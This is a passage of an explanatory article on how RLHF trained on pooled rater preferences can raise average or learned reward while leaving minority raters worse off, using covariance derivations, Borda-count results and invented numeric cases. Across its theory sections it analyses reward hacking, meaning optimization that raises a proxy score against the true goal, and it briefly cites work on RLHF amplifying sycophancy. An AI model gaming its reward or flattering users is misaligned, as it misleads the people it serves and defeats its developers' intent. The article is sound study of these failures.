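# When training on pooled human preferences leaves a minority of raters worse off

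## Training one policy on many raters, and what counts as being worse off

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn most of what they know by predicting text. Developers then usually train them on human preferences. People called raters compare pairs of answers, and the model shifts toward the kind of answer they pick. Raters disagree a good deal, but the standard method pools all their judgments to train a single model. Raters can like that model's answers more on average, while some of them like the answers less than the ones they got before.

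Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, built a simple case of this from public movie reviews. The majority wants positive, cheerful text and hardly cares about length. The minority wants concise text and doesn't care about its mood. One model has to write for both groups, and the prompt doesn't show which group the reader belongs to. Sometimes a short, cheerful answer suits everybody. When a cheerful tone takes extra words, training has to favor one group, and which one it favors depends on parts of the procedure that people may not have seen as a choice between groups.

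### The training pipeline

The procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), describes an influential version.

Supervised fine-tuning comes first. Contractors write good answers to sample prompts (about 13,000 prompts for InstructGPT), and the model learns to imitate those answers. The result is a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt. It serves as the reference policy, the starting point for measuring later gains and losses.

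Next comes the reward model. The language model produces several answers to the same prompt, raters say which they prefer, and the developers fit a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the reward. InstructGPT's contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. Turning choices into numbers requires an assumption about how the two relate, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model:

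P(rater prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

If two answers have equal reward, each wins half the time. An answer one point ahead wins 73% of the time, and one two points ahead wins 88%. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only differences matter, so adding five points to every answer to a prompt changes no prediction. The developers choose the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable. The formula has a single *r*, as if one set of values lay behind every comparison, which is false when raters disagree.

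In the last step, policy optimization, the developers adjust the language model to score well on the reward model without moving too far from where it started. They look for the policy π that maximizes

(expected reward of π's answers) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference policy and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average, over answers sampled from π, of the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under π to its probability under π_ref. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they diverge. The penalty is needed because a reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data. A policy that drifts too far from π_ref can, as Liu and colleagues put it, exploit weaknesses of the reward model instead of improving. The number β controls the strength of the penalty, so a smaller β means the policy is optimized more aggressively for reward.

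*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the exact solution to this problem. Under the best policy, each answer's probability is its probability under the reference policy multiplied by exp(reward/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. With β at 1, a one-point advantage in reward multiplies an answer's odds relative to another answer by about 2.7. With β at 0.1, the same advantage multiplies them by about 22,000, and in practice the policy almost always gives the top-scoring answer.

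Rafailov and colleagues inverted this solution to express an answer's reward in terms of how much more probable the trained policy makes it than the reference policy did. Direct preference optimization puts that expression into the Bradley-Terry formula and fits the policy directly to the comparisons, with no separate reward model or reinforcement learning, but it still pools the raters. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, note that such methods typically optimize average feedback and so tend to follow the majority group at the minority's expense.

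### Three different rewards

A *rater group* is a set of people whose preferences one can treat as alike, and a *minority group* is a rater group with a small share of the training data. A policy's *group reward* is how much the group values the policy's answers on average. Its *average reward* is the sum of the group rewards, each multiplied by the group's share of the training data. Nobody observes either reward directly. Training instead increases the *learned reward*, which is the score from the one reward model fitted to everyone's comparisons.

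More data does not generally make the learned reward a better estimate of the average reward, because a comparison records which answer a rater preferred but little about how much was at stake. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention it less, which helps most users slightly but badly hurts the students who need the money.

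This invented example shows how the averaging goes wrong. Suppose 80% of raters come from high-income families and value an answer with the grant information 0.1 points less than one without it, while the other 20% value it 1 point more. On average, raters value the answer with the grant information 0.12 points more. But if every rater always picks the answer they like better, that answer loses 80% of the comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry fit scores it 1.39 points lower than the other.

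Noise in the choices makes the learned difference more accurate here. If raters choose as erratically as the Bradley-Terry formula assumes, the wealthier students pick almost at random on so small a difference, the poorer ones pick the grant answer 73% of the time, and the learned difference is about 0.11, close to the true average. If the information is instead worth 10 points to the poorer students, the average difference rises to 1.92 but the learned difference reaches only 0.32, because a rater who cares enormously can do no more than choose the same answer every time. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) derives a general form of this effect for normally distributed data. The standard fit gives uncertain raters too much influence and confident raters too little, and in the limit it ignores raters whose choices never vary.

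A minority can lose out in two ways. The learned reward may differ from the average across raters, or it may match that average exactly and the policy that is best on average may still be bad for the minority.

### Worse off than what?

The second possibility needs only a small example, again with invented numbers. Take one prompt and three possible answers: a long cheerful one, a short plain one, and a compromise that is fairly short with one warm line. On a scale from 0 to 10 the majority values them at 10, 2 and 7. The minority values them at 2, 10 and 7. The majority has 80% of the training data, so the average values are 8.4, 3.6 and 7.0, and the reward model gets these exactly right. The reference policy gives the compromise half the time and each of the other answers a quarter of the time. Applying the exact solution above at different strengths of the KL penalty gives:

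| Policy | Majority's reward | Minority's reward | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Trained, β = 5 | 7.4 | 5.7 | 7.0 |
| Trained, β = 1 | 9.0 | 3.7 | 7.9 |
| Trained, β close to 0 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 8.4 |

The average reward rises with each row of the table while the minority's reward falls. By the last row, the minority's reward has dropped from 6.5 to 2. This is an *absolute loss* of 4.5, meaning the minority would have been better off if the developers had skipped preference training.

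A *shortfall* is the gap between what a group gets and some stated alternative, so its size depends on the alternative chosen. The minority's own best policy would always give the short plain answer, worth 10, so in the last row the minority is 8 points short of that. The max-min objective, another way of combining the groups, chooses the policy whose worst-off group does best. Here that policy would always give the compromise, and the minority is 5 points short of what it would get from that.

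Suppose only the starting point is different: the reference policy nearly always rambles, and both groups value rambling at 1. Training with β close to 0 still produces the long cheerful answer every time, and the minority still gets 2. That is now a gain of 1 point, so there is no absolute loss, but the two shortfalls are still 8 and 5.

A group that suffers an absolute loss must also fall short of its own best policy by at least as much, since keeping the reference policy was always an option. But a group with a large shortfall may have gained from training, lost from it, or stayed where it was. This distinction matters because much of the literature reports shortfalls. Chakraborty and colleagues define the "alignment gap" as the score of a group's own optimal policy on that group's reward minus the score of the pooled policy, with the KL penalty subtracted from both. Brodkey, Tamez and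 Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, use a ratio, the group's *distortion*. This is the average utility a group would get from its best fixed mix of answers, divided by what it actually gets, where the best mix is held to the same limit on distance from the reference policy. With no such limit, the minority in the last row of the table has a distortion of 10/2, or 5, whichever of the two starting points one assumes.

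Brodkey and colleagues also give a two-line example of how the conflict arises. Two equally common types of user face two answers, and each type values a different answer at 1 and the other at 0. If everyone gets the same mix of answers, the average value is one half, whatever the mix. A policy that adapts its answer to the user's type reaches 1, so groups with opposed tastes compete only when the policy must treat them the same.

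### Where a group's weight comes from

The result in the example depended heavily on the 80% figure, and in most pipelines nobody chooses that number. Chakraborty and colleagues show that when developers fit one reward model to pooled comparisons, its target preference probabilities are a sum of the groups' own probabilities, weighted by each group's contribution to the pool. A group's influence is therefore roughly proportional to the number of comparisons its members happened to supply.

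A few raters can supply most of the comparisons. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that when the researchers reviewed their crowdworkers, roughly 20 people accounted for about 80% of the data. The researchers had looked for workers who wrote interesting dialogues and kept working with them. They dropped the very weakest preferences and treated the rest as binary and of equal weight, although their interface had let raters state how strong each preference was. As a result, the tastes of a couple of dozen prolific people had most of the weight.

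The larger group of raters can even be the minority in the sense that matters for training, if it supplies fewer comparisons. Suppose eight raters prefer cheerful answers and supply 10 comparisons each, while two prefer short answers and supply 90 each. The two then supply 69% of the data, and with the values used above, the short plain answer has the highest average reward.

The loss function in OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* divides by the number of pairs in each ranking, so a contractor's weight depends on how many rankings they completed, not how many pairs those rankings contained. About 40 contractors did the work, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they agreed with one another about 73% of the time. To save money, OpenAI gave most comparisons to only one contractor, which makes it hard to see where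 the contractors disagreed. The researchers wrote that following the average labeler may be undesirable where people disagree, and that for text that mainly affects a minority group, one might want to give that group's labelers more weight.

Some researchers choose the weights deliberately. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, object that rater pools are typically convenience samples that over-represent some demographic groups. Their method first divides each rater's contribution by the number of comparisons that rater supplied, a step they call "one person, one voice". It then either trains only on a panel drawn by lot to match population quotas, or keeps everyone and weights each rater by the chance of landing on such a panel. Both versions base the weights on a stated target instead of on how the data happened to be collected, but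 someone still has to choose that target (here, American adults, matched on seven attributes such as age, religion and education).

Supplying a large share of the comparisons does little for a group if the answers being compared never differ in the way the group cares about. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, sampled answers from 21 models and checked which values they reflected. In 60 to 80% of cases, a set of four answers contained none that leaned toward traditional values, or none that leaned toward what the World Values Survey literature calls survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security. A rater with traditional values can make thousands of comparisons among secular answers and reveal almost nothing about that preference.

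Developers seldom explain how they made these decisions. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists the decisions every pipeline involves, including who annotates, what instructions they follow, and whether to preserve disagreement or average it out. It finds that the reasons for them in technical reports are "often partial, implicit, or left entirely unstated". As a result, a minority's weight may not match its share of the eventual users or any figure that someone would defend.

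Suppose a developer trains on pooled comparisons, and the learned reward rises while a minority group's reward falls below its level under the reference policy. One might call this reward hacking, where optimization raises a measured score at the expense of what its designers wanted it to track. Or one might say that the score worked as intended, but the two groups wanted different things and training favored the one with more weight. The question is which description fits, and whether the evidence for it shows absolute losses or only shortfalls.

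## Theory: when average reward rises and one group's reward falls

Suppose the learned reward exactly matches the true average reward, as in the earlier three-answer example. We can then calculate whether a group gains or loses if we know its share of the data, the tastes of each group and the answers the model already gives.

### The rate at which a group gains or loses

The calculation starts from the exact solution given earlier. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the solution's exponential form to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and notes that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

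It's easier to work with t = 1/β, which is zero for the reference policy and grows as the developers optimize harder. Write R(y) for the average reward of answer y and g(y) for the value one group puts on it. The policy is

π_t(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(t × R(y)) / Z(t)

where Z(t) makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking the logarithm and differentiating with respect to t gives

d/dt log π_t(y) = R(y) − E_t[R]

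Here E_t means the average over answers drawn from the current policy. An answer therefore gains probability when its average reward is above the policy's current mean, and loses probability when it is below. Multiplying by π_t(y) × g(y) and adding up over all answers gives the rate at which the group's reward changes:

d/dt E_t[g] = E_t[g × R] − E_t[g] × E_t[R] = Cov_t(g, R)

This is the covariance between the group's reward and the average reward under the current policy. If g is the average reward, the covariance is a variance, which can't be negative, so harder optimization never lowers the average reward. It can lower a single group's reward, because that group's covariance with the average can be negative.

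Two recent papers derive versions of this result for other quantities. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study a model's tendency to agree with a user's false beliefs. They also give the total change in a quantity from the reference policy, which is its covariance with exp(R/β) under the reference policy, divided by the mean of exp(R/β). (Their β is the inverse of the one used here.) Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, consider models trained on a weighted sum of objectives such as accuracy and conciseness. They show that a small training step changes each objective by roughly the step size times that objective's covariance with the weighted sum.

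Neither paper deals with groups of raters. The condition below comes from neither of them, though it only puts groups in the place of Lu and Jiang's objectives. Let the majority have share p of the data and reward M, and the minority share q = 1 − p and reward m. The average reward is pM + qm, so

Cov(m, R) = p × Cov(m, M) + q × Var(m)

The second term is the minority's own influence on training, and it always helps the minority. The first term is negative when the groups' tastes conflict on balance. The minority therefore loses from the very first step when, under the reference policy,

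p × (−Cov(m, M)) > q × Var(m)

The covariance between the two groups' values can be computed from pairs of answers drawn at random from the current policy. For each pair, the majority's difference in value between the two answers is multiplied by the minority's. The product is positive if the groups prefer the same answer and negative if they prefer different ones. The covariance is half the average of these products, so a few pairs that both groups care about a lot can outweigh many pairs on which they differ slightly.

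If two groups rank all the answers to a prompt in the same order, every product is zero or positive under any policy, so neither group's reward falls at any β. This holds even if the groups disagree about how much better one answer is than another. If the groups' preferences are unrelated and the covariance is zero, the minority still gains at first, because its preferences have some weight in the average.

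Whether the minority loses also depends on how strongly it feels. If it cared k times as much about every difference, the left side of the condition would grow by a factor of k and the right side by a factor of k². A minority that cares enough therefore avoids an immediate loss, provided the rewards reflect how much it cares. Ordinary comparisons often don't capture this. With many prompts, the total change depends on the covariance within each prompt, averaged over prompts, so a group can lose on some topics and still gain overall.

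### A minority that loses at once

A reference policy gives each of three possible answers a third of the time. In Case 1, the majority values the answers at 1, 0.5 and 0, and the minority values them at 0, 0.8 and 0.4. (The numbers in Cases 1 and 2 are invented.) If the majority makes up 80% of raters and the minority 20%, the average rewards are 0.80, 0.56 and 0.08.

Under the reference policy, the covariance between the groups' rewards is −0.067 and the variance of the minority's reward is 0.107. The left side of the condition is 0.8 × 0.067 = 0.053, which is greater than the right side, 0.2 × 0.107 = 0.021. The minority's reward therefore falls immediately, initially at a rate of 0.032 per unit of 1/β, while the average reward rises at 0.090.

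| Policy in Case 1 | Majority's reward | Minority's reward | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Trained, β = 1 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Trained, β = 0.2 | 0.87 | 0.19 | 0.73 |
| Trained, β close to 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 |

With these tastes, the minority would gain at first only if it supplied more than about 38% of the data or, at 20% of the data, cared more than 2.5 times as strongly.

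The conflict doesn't make this outcome inevitable. A policy that always gave the second answer would leave the majority at its starting value of 0.50 and raise the minority from 0.40 to 0.80. The average reward would be 0.56, the same to two decimal places as for the policy trained at β = 1, which raises the majority's reward but lowers the minority's. Average reward alone is therefore no reason to prefer either policy.

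Always giving the second answer moves the model much further from the reference policy, which the KL penalty discourages. The KL divergence is 1.10, compared with 0.04 for the policy trained at β = 1. But a smaller change also helps both groups. Suppose the model replaces the third answer with the second, so that the probabilities become 1/3, 2/3 and 0. The majority's reward rises to 0.67, the minority's to 0.53 and the average to 0.64. This policy's KL divergence is 0.46, about the same as the 0.47 of the policy trained at β = 0.2. The trained policy's average reward is 0.09 higher, but its reward for the minority is 0.19 instead of 0.53.

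### A minority that gains first and loses later

In Case 2, the majority values the three answers at 1, 0.7 and 0, and the minority values them at 0.3, 1 and 0, so the averages are 0.86, 0.76 and 0. The reference policy and the 80/20 split are as before. The two groups disagree about which answer is best, but both think the third is worthless. The covariance between the two groups' rewards under the reference policy is +0.088, and the minority gains from early training.

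| Policy in Case 2 | Majority's reward | Minority's reward | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Trained, β = 1 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Trained, β = 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| Trained, β = 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.38 | 0.85 |
| Trained, β close to 0 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.86 |

As β decreases, the minority's reward peaks at about 0.57 near β = 0.31, then drops below its starting level once β is below about 0.07. At first, training mostly takes probability from the answer nobody likes. By the peak, that answer has only about 3.5% of the probability, and further optimization mainly moves probability from the minority's favorite answer to the majority's. The covariance changes sign because it is computed over the current policy's answers, and the policy has changed. As β falls from 0.2 to 0.05, the average reward rises by only 0.03, while the minority's falls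 by 0.18.

A developer who checked the minority's reward at β = 1 or β = 0.2 would see an improvement and might conclude that the minority was safe. Shapira and colleagues warn of a similar reversal with sycophancy. As optimization gets stronger, the exponential weighting depends increasingly on the highest-scoring answers, so a few rare answers can reverse the direction of the change.

A group's reward can change direction during training only if there are at least three possible answers. Lu and Jiang work out the case of two, where the covariance is the product of the two answers' probabilities and the two differences in reward. The covariance keeps the same sign as the probabilities change, so a group whose reward falls at the start of training continues to lose reward. With four or more answers, the minority's reward can rise, fall and rise again if the reference policy gives the higher-scoring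 answers low enough probabilities.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways the true reward can change as one optimizes a proxy, a measurable stand-in for it: the true reward can improve steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or decline immediately. The paper uses "reward hacking" only for a rise followed by a fall. If the minority's reward is treated as the true reward, Case 1 is an immediate decline and Case 2 is reward hacking. By this definition, the hacking in Case 2 starts at the peak, near β = 0.31. Between there and β = 0.07, the minority gets less than it would have if the developers had stopped earlier, but it does not yet suffer an absolute loss.

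Both patterns also appear when developers leave the model's parameters unchanged, sample several answers to each prompt and return the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N. With the same three answers and the same averages, the minority's reward in Case 1 is 0.31 with two samples and 0.15 with four. In Case 2 it rises from 0.43 to 0.50 with two samples and falls to 0.39 with five.

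### How well the covariance predicts real training

Training would follow this curve in an idealized case where each small step multiplies every answer's probability by exp(step size × reward) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Many such steps produce exactly the policies above, with β shrinking as the steps add up. Real training may not follow the curve, because a language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, and a change that improves one answer can alter others.

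Lu and Jiang compared covariances with actual results for objectives rather than groups, so their evidence about groups is useful but indirect. They trained a small language model to follow formatting constraints while being helpful and concise. Helpfulness had a negative covariance with the weighted sum on 42% of the training prompts, a far larger share than for the other objectives. Helpfulness ended 0.04 below its starting value, while constraint following gained 0.19. These results support the formula only modestly, because helpfulness's average covariance was slightly positive and its decline had a standard deviation of 0.03 over three runs.

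The covariance did not predict a much larger decline in summarization. The model's score for coverage fell from 0.241 to 0.054 as its summaries shrank from 44 tokens (words or word fragments) to about 4, yet under 2% of the prompts had a negative covariance. Lu and Jiang attribute this to the fact that the law holds for a single update and doesn't predict where many updates will lead. A positive covariance under the reference policy is therefore weak evidence that a minority won't end up worse off, as Case 2 shows even for ideal training.

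Lu and Jiang also checked whether unstable training, rather than competition between objectives, caused the declines. On a set of mathematics problems, a model trained for accuracy alone finished with 53.5% correct, compared with 35.9% for the same model trained on accuracy, clarity and conciseness together. Most of the decline from peak accuracy came from combining the objectives. Accuracy under the combined training still finished well above where it started, so combining the objectives made the gain smaller but didn't cause a net loss.

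### Hackable pairs

Researchers disagree about what reward hacking means, and whether the two cases count as hacking depends on the definition. Applying the definitions here means assuming that the average reward is the proxy and the minority's reward is the true reward. Someone who takes the average to be the true reward wouldn't count either case as hacking.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a pair of reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if switching between two policies in the set can raise the first reward while lowering the second. They illustrate this with a cleaning robot whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally. If the robot is rewarded only for the attic, cleaning the attic alone earns more reward than cleaning the other two rooms but is worse for the owner, so the pair is hackable.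 If it is rewarded for the attic and the bedroom, switching to a higher-scoring choice of rooms never leaves the owner worse off, so the pair is unhackable.

The robot chooses from a finite list of options, whereas a language model gives each answer with some probability. The main theorem, which covers the second case, is much more restrictive. It applies to any set of policies that contains an *open set*, roughly a region where the probabilities can be adjusted slightly in every direction. If two rewards are unhackable on such a set, either one of them is constant across the set or both rank its policies in the same order. The abstract mentions only the first exception. The theorem covers the set of all policies and the set of those that come close to the best possible proxy score, so considering only policies that a good training method might find doesn't avoid the problem.

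The reason is easy to see with one prompt and three answers. The policies fill a triangle, with one answer at each corner, and policies with the same expected reward lie on straight parallel lines. If the lines for two rewards run in different directions, there is always a change in policy that raises one reward and lowers the other. The two rewards have the same lines and increase in the same direction only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the theorem with a more general argument that compares the directions in which the two rewards increase at each policy.

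Both cases are hackable. In Case 1, switching from always giving the second answer to always giving the first raises the average reward from 0.56 to 0.80 and lowers the minority's reward from 0.8 to 0. In Case 2, the same switch raises the average from 0.76 to 0.86 and lowers the minority's reward from 1 to 0.3.

But almost any pair of rewards is hackable, including some where training does no harm. Suppose the majority values three answers at 1, 0.9 and 0, and the minority values them at 1, 0.1 and 0. Both groups rank the answers in the same order, so training on the average never hurts either of them. The pair is still hackable. If a policy gives the first and third answers with equal probability, the average reward and the minority's reward are both 0.50. Switching to always giving the second answer would raise the average to 0.74 and cut the minority's reward to 0.10, though training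 on the average would never make that switch.

A pair of rewards can be unhackable if the model is restricted to a finite set of policies. In this last example, if the model must always give the same answer, the two groups rank the three available policies identically, so the pair is unhackable. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set containing at least two policies that behave differently, every reward forms an unhackable pair with some reward that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects a small gap in this result by adding the condition that the policies must not all lie on a single line, as they would if each were a different mix of the same two answers. The theorem shows only that such a reward exists, and a particular minority's reward may not be one. In Cases 1 and 2, the pair stays hackable even with these three policies.

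The policies that training produces as β varies form a curve. This set is infinite but contains no open region. Skalse and colleagues only partly characterize such sets, and their examples include both hackable and unhackable pairs. For this curve, the covariance determines whether the pair is hackable. The average reward always rises along the curve unless it is constant, so the pair is hackable there exactly when the minority's reward falls somewhere, which requires a negative covariance at that point. When restricted to the policies that ideal training can reach, the definition of hackability separates Cases 1 and 2 from the harmless example.

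Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable pair is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Training on the proxy is unlikely to find a policy with a low proxy score and a high true reward, but the definition counts such a policy just as much as one with a high proxy score and a low true reward. They suggest ignoring disagreements below some size, or weighting policies by how likely training is to encounter them. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) raises a related objection, that knowing a pair is hackable isn't enough to tell whether the trained policy will do well or badly.

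### Hacking as a fall below the base policy

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) aim to define reward hacking in a way that fits what designers do. They argue that designers choose a proxy because it seems to track the true goal in ordinary behavior. In a traffic simulation, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes because the two go together when people drive normally. But a policy optimized for average speed learns to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic flows freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

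Under their definition, a reward is a proxy only if it correlates positively with the true reward under a base policy, which for language models is the reference policy. This rules out cases such as training on the exact negative of the true reward, which does harm but was never a plausible way to pursue the goal. Hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did, so it is an absolute loss. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the definition as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues.

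In Case 2, the correlation between the average reward and the minority's reward under the reference policy is 0.65, so the average qualifies as a proxy. The policy trained at β = 0.2 leaves the minority better off, so it isn't hacking. At β = 0.05, the minority's reward falls from its starting level of 0.43 to 0.38, which is hacking. But this definition leaves out the groups whose tastes conflict most with the average. In Case 1, the correlation is −0.33, so the average was never a proxy and the minority's loss doesn't count as hacking, even though it starts sooner and ends with the minority getting nothing.

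When the correlation is positive, Laidlaw and colleagues can limit the damage. If r is the correlation, they prove that

(gain in true reward)/σ_true ≥ (1/r) × [(gain in proxy reward)/σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

The two σ's are the standard deviations of the rewards under the base policy. The χ² divergence also measures distance from the base policy, but it penalizes answers that were very unlikely under that policy more heavily than the KL divergence does. For the policy trained at β = 0.2 in Case 2, the bound guarantees the minority a gain of at least 0.096, and its actual gain is 0.126. At β = 0.05, the bound allows a loss of up to 0.053, and the actual loss is 0.050. So the bound can be quite tight, but developers can use it for a minority only if they know how the minority's reward correlates with the average.

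Laidlaw and colleagues also ran a language-model experiment in which a larger reward model stood in for the true reward. The true reward fell from 16.37 to 9.16 with no penalty for leaving the base policy. It rose to 16.81 with the best setting of the usual KL penalty and to 16.94 with a χ² penalty. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) extends the approach by training a policy against a set of sufficiently correlated rewards. That might protect a minority like the one in Case 2, but presumably not the one in Case 1, whose correlation has the wrong sign.

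With more than one prompt, the correlation requirement can depend on differences in reward that don't affect training. Laidlaw and colleagues compute the correlation over all prompts and answers together, while the effect of training depends on the covariance within each prompt. Suppose Case 1 describes every prompt, except that on half of them both groups value every answer one point more. Training produces the same policy and the minority loses just as much. But the overall correlation rises from −0.33 to +0.63 because both rewards are now higher on the same prompts, so the average reward counts as a proxy and the same loss counts as hacking. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt are unaffected by a constant added to all of them, so that constant would be arbitrary in a reward learned from such comparisons. Measuring the correlation within each prompt would remove the ambiguity,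 and Case 1 would again fall outside the definition.

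## Theory: what a single reward model learns from raters who disagree

The calculations so far assumed that the learned reward equals the average reward. Under that assumption, optimizing harder can hurt a minority but never lowers the average. When raters disagree, the assumption usually fails, and training can then both hurt the minority and lower the average.

### Learned reward up, average reward down

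A single reward model can give a higher reward to the answer that raters value less on average. Suppose 80% of raters value answer A at 0.6 and answer B at 0.5, while the other 20% value A at 0 and B at 1. The average value is 0.48 for A and 0.60 for B. But if raters always choose the answer they value more, A wins 80% of the comparisons and, as in the Pell Grant example, its learned reward is 1.39 points higher.

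The table shows the results of training on this reward, starting from a reference policy that gives each answer half the time. B's learned reward is set to zero.

| Policy | How often it gives A | Learned reward | Majority's reward | Minority's reward | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 50% | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Trained, β = 1 | 80% | 1.11 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
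| Trained, β = 0.5 | 94% | 1.30 | 0.59 | 0.06 | 0.49 |
| Trained, β close to 0 | 100% | 1.39 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.48 |

The learned reward rises with each row while the average reward falls. By the last row, the majority has gained 0.05 and the minority has an absolute loss of 0.5. The covariance rule still holds with the learned reward in place of the average reward, but here the learned and average rewards have a negative covariance.

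Noisy choices can prevent the reversal, as they did in the Pell Grant example. Suppose a rater picks an answer with probability 1/(1 + exp(−s × d)), where d is how much more the rater values it than the alternative and s is how consistently raters choose. At s = 1, raters pick A in only 47.4% of the comparisons, and the learned reward is correctly higher for B. Once s passes about 5, they pick A more than half the time, and the learned reward is wrongly higher for A.

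Even ordinary noise does not protect a minority that has enough at stake. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with s = 1 in which 90% of raters value two answers at 0.5 and 1, while the other 10% find the second answer offensive and value them at 0.5 and −10. The second answer has the lower average value (−0.1 against 0.5) but wins 56% of the comparisons. If the reference policy gave both answers equally often, training toward the second would lower the minority's average value from −4.75 to −10.

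### The Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rater's choice but that the reward model isn't given, such as the rater's group. They prove that the fitted reward ranks answers by their *Borda count* rather than by their average utility across raters. An answer's Borda count is the probability that it beats an alternative drawn at random, averaged over raters. The name comes from a voting rule in which each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate gets a point for every rival placed below it.

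The proof uses the fact that, in the best Bradley-Terry fit, each answer's predicted win rate against all the other answers together equals its actual win rate. The predicted rate rises with the answer's reward, so an answer that wins more often must get a higher reward.

The theorem assumes a finite set of answers, pairs drawn uniformly at random, unlimited comparisons, and a reward model that can assign any score to any answer. A real reward model is a neural network trained on limited data, so it should follow the Borda count only approximately. The theorem also covers only the order of the rewards, but their sizes affect the policy too, except when β is close to zero and the policy gives the top-scoring answer.

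The Borda count can also favor the minority. In another invented example, 60% of raters value answers X, Y and Z at 1, 0.3 and 0, and the other 40% value them at 0, 0.6 and 0.3. X has the highest average value (0.60, against 0.42 for Y and 0.12 for Z), and 60% of raters prefer it to either alternative. But every rater prefers Y to Z, so Y wins 70% of its comparisons overall, while X wins 60%. The learned reward therefore ranks Y first. If the reference policy gives each answer a third of the time, training toward Y doubles the minority's reward from 0.3 to 0.6 and cuts the majority's from 0.43 to 0.30.

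Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned reward can order answers wrongly even when most raters prefer the answer with the higher average in every pair. They also note that the Borda count gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. In this example, the majority could get X ranked first by claiming to prefer Z to Y.

Under the Borda count, each rater in effect scores an answer by its percentile among all the answers, ranked by that rater's own values. An answer at the bottom of someone's list gets the same score from that person whether they find it slightly dull or deeply offensive. When a rater's values follow a roughly normal distribution, the percentile levels off at both ends, so extreme values count for less than they would in an average of the raters' values. Siththaranjan and colleagues don't treat this as simply a defect, since serving the people with the most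 extreme preferences could be dangerous.

They also give a condition under which the learned reward ranks answers by their average value across raters. The difference between a randomly chosen rater's value for an answer and the average value must be independent across answers and follow the same distribution for every answer, with some probability of being close to zero. This condition describes random error reasonably well but describes a minority group poorly, because its members differ from the majority in the same direction on the same answers.

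### The answers in the comparison pool

An answer's Borda count depends on which other answers it is compared with. Shirali and colleagues show that direct preference optimization also follows the Borda count, with each comparison answer weighted by how often it appears in the data. In one of their examples, one group values three answers at 6, 1 and 4, and an equally large group values them at 3, 9 and 4. The second answer has the highest average. The first two answers appear equally often in the comparisons. If the third answer's share of the data rises from 2% to 4%, the learned reward switches from favoring the second answer to favoring the first, even though nobody's preferences have changed. The switch would happen even with unlimited data.

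To see how common this is, the researchers used 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys, treating the answer options as alternatives. Changing how often each option appears in comparisons could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions, about 20%, and the top option for 136. The researchers inferred each group's rewards from its survey answers using a model of choice, so these results don't directly measure how much people value the options.

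Departing from the average can also help a minority, as another of their examples shows. Three equally large groups judge summaries. The first values short, medium and long summaries at 0, 1 and 4, the second at 4, 1 and 0, and the third at 0, 1 and 0. Short and long summaries tie for the highest average, 1.33, but the medium summary has a slightly higher Borda count. Shirali and colleagues call this "mediocrity promotion", but always giving the medium summary leaves every group with 1, and no other policy does as well for the worst-off group.

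### What anonymous comparisons leave open

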